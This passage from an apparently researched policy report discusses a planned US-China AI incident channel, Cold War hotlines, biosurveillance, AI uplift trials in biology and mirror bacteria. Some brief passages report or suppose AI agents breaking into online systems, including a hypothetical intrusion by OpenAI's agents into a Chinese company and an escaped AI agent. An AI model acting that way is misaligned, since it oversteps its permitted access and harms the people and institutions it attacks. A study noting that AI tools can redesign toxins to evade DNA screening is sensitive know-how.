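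The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

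Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not describe them or say when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The leaders therefore did discuss AI within the promised month. The officials' dialogue was a separate meeting. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had set it for the 27th, but whether it went ahead is unconfirmed.

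As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for using the planned US-China AI incident channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also reports that, according to Triolo, both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents,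 and probably technical staff dedicated to the channel.

Under Triolo's threshold, the Hugging Face attack would have led to a message if the victim had been Chinese, but under Chan's it would not have. A low threshold gives both sides practice and makes the first serious message less alarming, but it also reveals more about a country's companies to a rival.

### What earlier hotlines carried

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important letters. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, which operators still test every hour. It carried written messages because leaders and translators need time to think and spoken remarks are easy to misunderstand.

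During the war between Israel and its neighbours in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American ship. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the area only to help the crew. The message worked because Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and why.

Later hotlines handled more routine matters. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open centres that would notify each other of missile tests, so that neither would mistake one for an attack. The United States and Russia extended the arrangement to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, but the interference had begun long before, so the message served more as a protest.

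China has sometimes left American calls unanswered. After a US spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed to a direct telephone link in 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take an American call. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

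A message can also reach an institution but not the people there who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be a missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. Services Australia made a similar but less dangerous mistake when it left OpenAI's email about Medicare unread for 36 hours.

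When an incident involves AI, a government may not know what its own side has done. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July and Beijing had used the channel on 14 July to ask whether Americans were responsible. OpenAI did not find out until about 20 July, so American officials could not have answered correctly for almost a week. If they had denied it, China might have stopped believing American messages on the channel. They would have done better to reply that they did not know yet, that they were asking every large developer to check its logs, and that they would write again the next day.

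## Early warning and response for engineered biological threats

The first evidence of a biological attack would probably be sick people in a hospital, and their doctors would have good reason to assume that the infection was natural. A government would also have no record like the logs it can ask developers to check when it suspects an AI agent of causing damage abroad.

### An attack that looked like food poisoning

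In the autumn of 1984, 751 people in the small town of The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had put the bacteria in restaurant salad bars to see whether they could keep people from voting in a county election. State investigators at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. They learned of the attack a year later, when Rajneesh accused members of his group and police found the same strain in the group's laboratory.

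Britain is trying to get better at telling attacks from accidents and natural outbreaks. Its forensic laboratories have run a first computer exercise with Canada on spotting signs of genetic engineering, and they expect to have a basic working capability in 2027, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). This would help with an altered virus, but it would not have helped in Oregon, where the salmonella was an ordinary strain.

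A pathogen also spreads by itself, but unlike an escaped AI agent, it can't be stopped by switching off computers. Responders have to slow it down person by person, with tests, isolation and vaccines.

The tools of biology are also more widely spread than the most advanced AI models, which only a few companies train. Thousands of laboratories work with DNA, nearly all of them for good purposes. The best place for a check is probably the companies that make DNA to order, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. In Britain they do this under voluntary guidance, and the government plans to decide by mid-2027 whether to require it by law.

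In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers patched the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Wittmann's team had told the makers before publishing, but they may not get advance warning next time.

### What Biopreparat gave away

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and secretly worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

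Western agencies got one strong sign that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

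Even the officials who were right about Sverdlovsk knew little about Biopreparat, a separate organisation. They learned how large it was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American inspectors later visited four of its sites and met evasions and denials. Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States in 1992 and described what Pasechnik had not.

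Satellites were of little use against Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. A tank for growing bacteria is about as likely to stand in a vaccine plant as in a weapons plant so, by Bayes' rule, a photograph of one hardly changes the odds that the plant makes weapons. The atomic bomb programme needed uranium ore and left radioactive dust, but Biopreparat had no equivalent of either. A small group today would need far fewer buildings and people than Biopreparat did.

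Insiders are valuable sources, but agencies can rely on them too much. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi informant known as Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up.

### From a sick patient to an alarm

Since agencies may never see an attack being prepared, a government has to detect the outbreak well. Biosurveillance traditionally starts when a sick patient sees a doctor, who sends a sample to a laboratory. The laboratory tests for the germs it expects, and officials notice if the number of cases is unusual. Every step takes days, and a test for influenza cannot find a new virus.

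Infected people shed genetic material from many germs into the sewers, so testing wastewater can detect infections across a whole district, including among people who never see a doctor. Britain has routinely tested sewage for polio since 2014. In 2022 laboratories found the virus in London's sewage, and health officials offered a booster vaccine to every child there aged one to nine, although nobody had been paralysed. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has since built a system that can collect and analyse wastewater from 31 sites. It has used the system to look for 12 priority pathogens, which means it would miss a germ that is not on the list.

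Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a germ that nobody thought to look for, including an engineered one. Eighteen National Health Service sites are setting up the method for patients with severe lung infections. According to the UK government, they reach a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The UK Health Security Agency also combines data from eight large hospitals. Last winter its system found a suspected cause in more than 90 per cent of about 900 samples. Most of these causes were presumably familiar germs, so the figure does not measure how reliably the system would recognise a new one.

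A simple formula gives the value of an earlier alarm. If infections double every d days, detecting an outbreak at a smaller share of the population gains

d × log₂(later share / earlier share) days.

If infections double every five days and officials detect an outbreak after 0.1 per cent of the population has caught the disease instead of 1 per cent, they gain about 17 days (5 × log₂(10)). In a country of 69 million people, they would detect it at 69,000 infections instead of 690,000.

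The best method depends on how severe the disease is. The table is based on an outbreak that starts with one person and doubles every five days, assuming that patients who need hospital care arrive ten days after infection and that hospitals sequence one in ten of them.

| What triggers the alarm | Infections by then | Days since the first infection |
|---|---|---|
| First sequenced patient, if 1 in 100 infected people needs hospital care | 4,000 | 60 |
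| Wastewater, at 0.1 per cent of the population | 69,000 | 80 |
| First sequenced patient, if 1 in 10,000 needs hospital care | 400,000 | 93 |
| Any method that works only at 1 per cent | 690,000 | 97 |

Hospital sequencing detects a severe disease 20 days before wastewater monitoring does, provided that someone recognises the first odd result. Wastewater monitoring works better for diseases that are mostly mild or that take years to cause symptoms, as HIV does, so a country needs both. If attackers infected 1,000 people at once, wastewater monitoring would detect the outbreak after about 30 days instead of 80, because the outbreak would have skipped its first ten doublings.

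Detecting an outbreak earlier costs more because it requires more sequencing. Suppose a virus makes up one in ten million of the genetic fragments in sewage when 1 per cent of people are infected. At 0.1 per cent it would make up one in 100 million, and the laboratory would have to read ten times as many fragments to have the same chance of finding it. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If UKHSA tested all 31 sites every week for all 12 pathogens, it would run about 19,000 tests a year, and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would produce about 19 false alarms.

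Governments also tend to stop paying for monitoring once a crisis is over. England ended its Covid-19 sewage monitoring in 2022. The UK government now admits it has been "too often risk-averse" about using new detection technology.

### Three days to notify the world

The International Health Regulations, a treaty overseen by the World Health Organization (WHO), require a country that detects a dangerous outbreak to tell others. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. They ask whether the event could seriously harm public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, they must notify the WHO in every case.

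When the WHO hears of an outbreak from a source other than the affected country, it can ask that country to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.

These deadlines are strict. If infections doubled every five days, they would grow by about half in the full 72 hours. But the first deadline starts only when the report reaches national officials, so it doesn't apply to a local official who withholds information. The WHO also cannot punish a government that is late. A government that reports promptly may suffer for it, since other countries often close their borders to its citizens and goods.

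The United States rejected the latest amendments to the regulations in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. It may now learn of some outbreaks later or through less direct channels.

### Who warned about Covid-19

The first public warnings of Covid-19 came within a day of the first official notices in Wuhan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan alert hospitals to an unexplained pneumonia, and ProMED, an online disease-alert service, picks up the news |
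| 31 December | The WHO's China office finds a public notice about the cases |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China replies, and reports 44 cases |
| 20 January | China confirms that the disease spreads between people |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency |
| 23 March | The UK government orders a lockdown |

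China took two days to answer a request that it should have answered in one under the regulations. Britain took much longer to act, locking down 83 days after the WHO learned of the outbreak and more than 60 days after the Chinese government confirmed that people were infecting each other.

In *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2023), the political scientist Erik Dahl blames the American failure on both the people who gave warnings and the people who received them. Health experts and intelligence agencies had warned of a pandemic for years, but Dahl argues that such general warnings rarely move leaders. He says leaders need specific warnings, early enough to act on, and must be willing to listen. He finds that the specific warnings about Covid-19 came late and were too weak, that the Trump administration disliked scientific advice, and that the country's fragmented health system slowed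 the response.

According to Bob Woodward's book *Rage* (2020), national security adviser Robert O'Brien told President Trump on 28 January that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. Trump restricted travel from China three days later but did not declare an emergency for another six weeks.

Two inquiries describe the same delay elsewhere. An independent panel that reviewed the international response for the WHO concluded in 2021 that the organisation could have declared an emergency by 22 January 2020, and that too many countries then spent February waiting to see what would happen. Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, in its second report in November 2025, called February 2020 "a lost month". Citing modelling, it said that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate depends heavily on the model's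 assumptions, including how much people would have changed their behaviour without an order.

Officials had some excuse for hesitating over COVID-19. SARS had died out in 2003, and critics accused governments of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. But Taiwan started checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, with little more information than anyone else had. It had suffered badly from SARS and had a plan and a command centre ready.

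An alarm 17 days earlier would therefore have achieved little in Britain, which waited a month before acting. Its preparations were designed for influenza, which also left ministers with few measures to choose from once they decided to act.

### Exercise Pegasus and the new British plans

In the autumn of 2025, Britain tested its preparations in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in its history. On three main days spread over several weeks, thousands of people, from emergency workers to ministers, dealt with the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and its spread through the population. The designers invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The designers kept the details secret so that the players could not prepare answers.

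Basing the exercise on something other than influenza addressed an obvious weakness in the old plans. It is too early to say how well Britain did. The UK Government warned in 2025 that reporting on an exercise of this size could take up to 12 months, and the Cabinet Office now aims to publish the report in winter 2026, at least a year after the exercise.

The UK government published its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) in March without waiting for the report, though several months later than planned. The strategy uses the early findings and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* lists measures including larger stocks of testing chemicals, new services for mass testing and contact tracing, and a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill". Officials will keep the bill ready so they do not have to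 write emergency legislation during an outbreak, as they did in 2020.

Under the new approach to biosurveillance, launched in July 2026, departments are to share data by default and concentrate on methods that can detect any pathogen. Fourteen departments and agencies already use the Biothreats Radar, a shared system that combines government data with public reports of outbreaks. Officials used it in spring 2026, when hantavirus broke out on the cruise ship MV *Hondius*. In response, Britain sent a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena and parachuted military medics onto Tristan da Cunha. The outbreak was a useful test, but hantavirus is a known disease and the ship's passengers were easy to identify.

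Planning for engineered diseases lags behind. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers 22 health risks, none of which is a deliberate release. UKHSA decided that its method did not suit an entirely hypothetical disease, and it expects a new disease to resemble one of its scenarios. That expectation is reasonable for hospital planning but may fail if someone designs a pathogen to resist the usual drugs or vaccines. The forensic laboratories plan to hold a tabletop exercise on a deliberate release by mid-2027.

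The new biosecurity centres will take longest:

- At Weybridge, where scientists study animal diseases, the main laboratory is in the final stages of design, and builders have started on temporary facilities.
- At Harlow, the future home of UKHSA's laboratories, the business case is awaiting final approval. The National Audit Office reported in 2024 that the site would open in 2036 at the earliest, 15 years later than first planned.
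- At Porton Down, the defence ministry's research site, the government has announced £580 million for a new laboratory.

All three organisations still have working laboratories, so Britain has some protection in the meantime. But if a technology's doubling time is measured in months, a building planned for 2036 should be designed to adapt easily to new equipment.

### Three American offices after the changes of 2025

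The United States created three bodies that could help with early warning of biological threats. All three still exist on paper or in reduced form, but they may not work well.

The Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics opened in 2022 as part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its founders hoped it would do for epidemics what the National Weather Service does for storms. It was still operating after the first staff cuts of 2025, since it published a forecast for the 2025–26 winter season that August. Its current size and output are unconfirmed.

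Congress created the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022 to coordinate the agencies that would respond to a pandemic. It had 15 employees in 2024, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). By the following summer they had all left. Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* noted that the White House then had no senior official for pandemics, biosecurity or biodefence.

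The office was still empty on 17 May 2026, when the WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. In July the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a Food and Drug Administration official and vaccine sceptic. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed her as director in November. The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* counts her as the only employee, while SEJ counts two. SEJ may be including Rachel Idowu, who handles biological emergencies at the National Security Council and works with Brenner. A former adviser to the office called both women very experienced but said they needed a full staff.

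The third body is the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which is supposed to lead intelligence work on foreign biological threats. When Tulsi Gabbard cut the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in August 2025, she planned to dissolve the centre and move its work to other parts of her office, according to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff*. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* described this as "refocusing" its functions. The U.S. Code's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* still requires the president to have such a centre, and the intelligence legislation that the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) published in December contains a section on it. ODNI's web page *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* was still online in July 2026, but an old page is weak evidence that the centre still operates.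 It is unconfirmed whether the centre still works as a separate unit.

Gabbard's defence was that her office had grown too large and that other teams could do the same work. Other teams may be able to do the analysis, but in an outbreak of unknown origin, health officials would need to know which intelligence official to call, and a named centre makes that easier. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies before the next crisis. Hiring a dozen people for the pandemic office would be cheap, and the law that created it is still in force.

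### Does AI make an attack easier?

The best direct evidence is a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly gave 153 novices access to either AI language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic code.

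Of the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. Combining the tasks in a further analysis, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

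The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It cannot rule out a smaller effect, because only about nine people finished the sequence. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

AISI's finding that AI made novices almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol is consistent with this, because people learn laboratory work mostly by practice.

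Developers are more worried about people who already have training. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders cannot fully check either judgement, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in where it sets that threshold. The first statement is more believable because it is unlikely to help sales.

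Both results could be right, because a trained team can use advice that a novice could not follow. Biopreparat had enough trained staff, so AI might matter most to groups in between, with a few competent biologists but gaps in their knowledge. No randomised trial has yet tested such a group.

The trial is also becoming outdated, since its models were about 15 months old by November 2026. A government could fund a repeat of the trial every year with the latest models and more participants. It doesn't need to wait for the results before acting, because faster detection would also help against natural diseases, and screening DNA orders is cheap compared with a pandemic.

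### A warning about mirror life

Scientists have warned about mirror bacteria long before anyone could create them. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness.

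In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules and might not respond properly to mirror versions. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade. They urged scientists not to try and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Several of them, including Adamala, had themselves worked towards mirror cells.

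A mirror bacterium might not find enough to eat, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and her colleagues argued that some nutrients have no handedness, and that engineers could alter the bacterium to use others. Nobody can test this directly without making the organism. Other researchers worry that restrictions would hold back useful work on mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body, but the group did not propose restricting such molecules.

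Mirror biology is an unusually easy case of Collingridge's dilemma because scientists understood the possible harm early and no industry yet depends on the technology. The UK government lists it among its medium- and longer-term concerns and plans to discuss it with other countries, but has not proposed a ban.

Governments could also commit now to how they would respond if a laboratory announced a working mirror-image ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and scientists would probably need a mirror-image one before they could build a mirror bacterium, so the announcement would be a warning sign. Researchers disagree about whether work should stop before anyone makes such a ribosome, because it could also make useful drugs.
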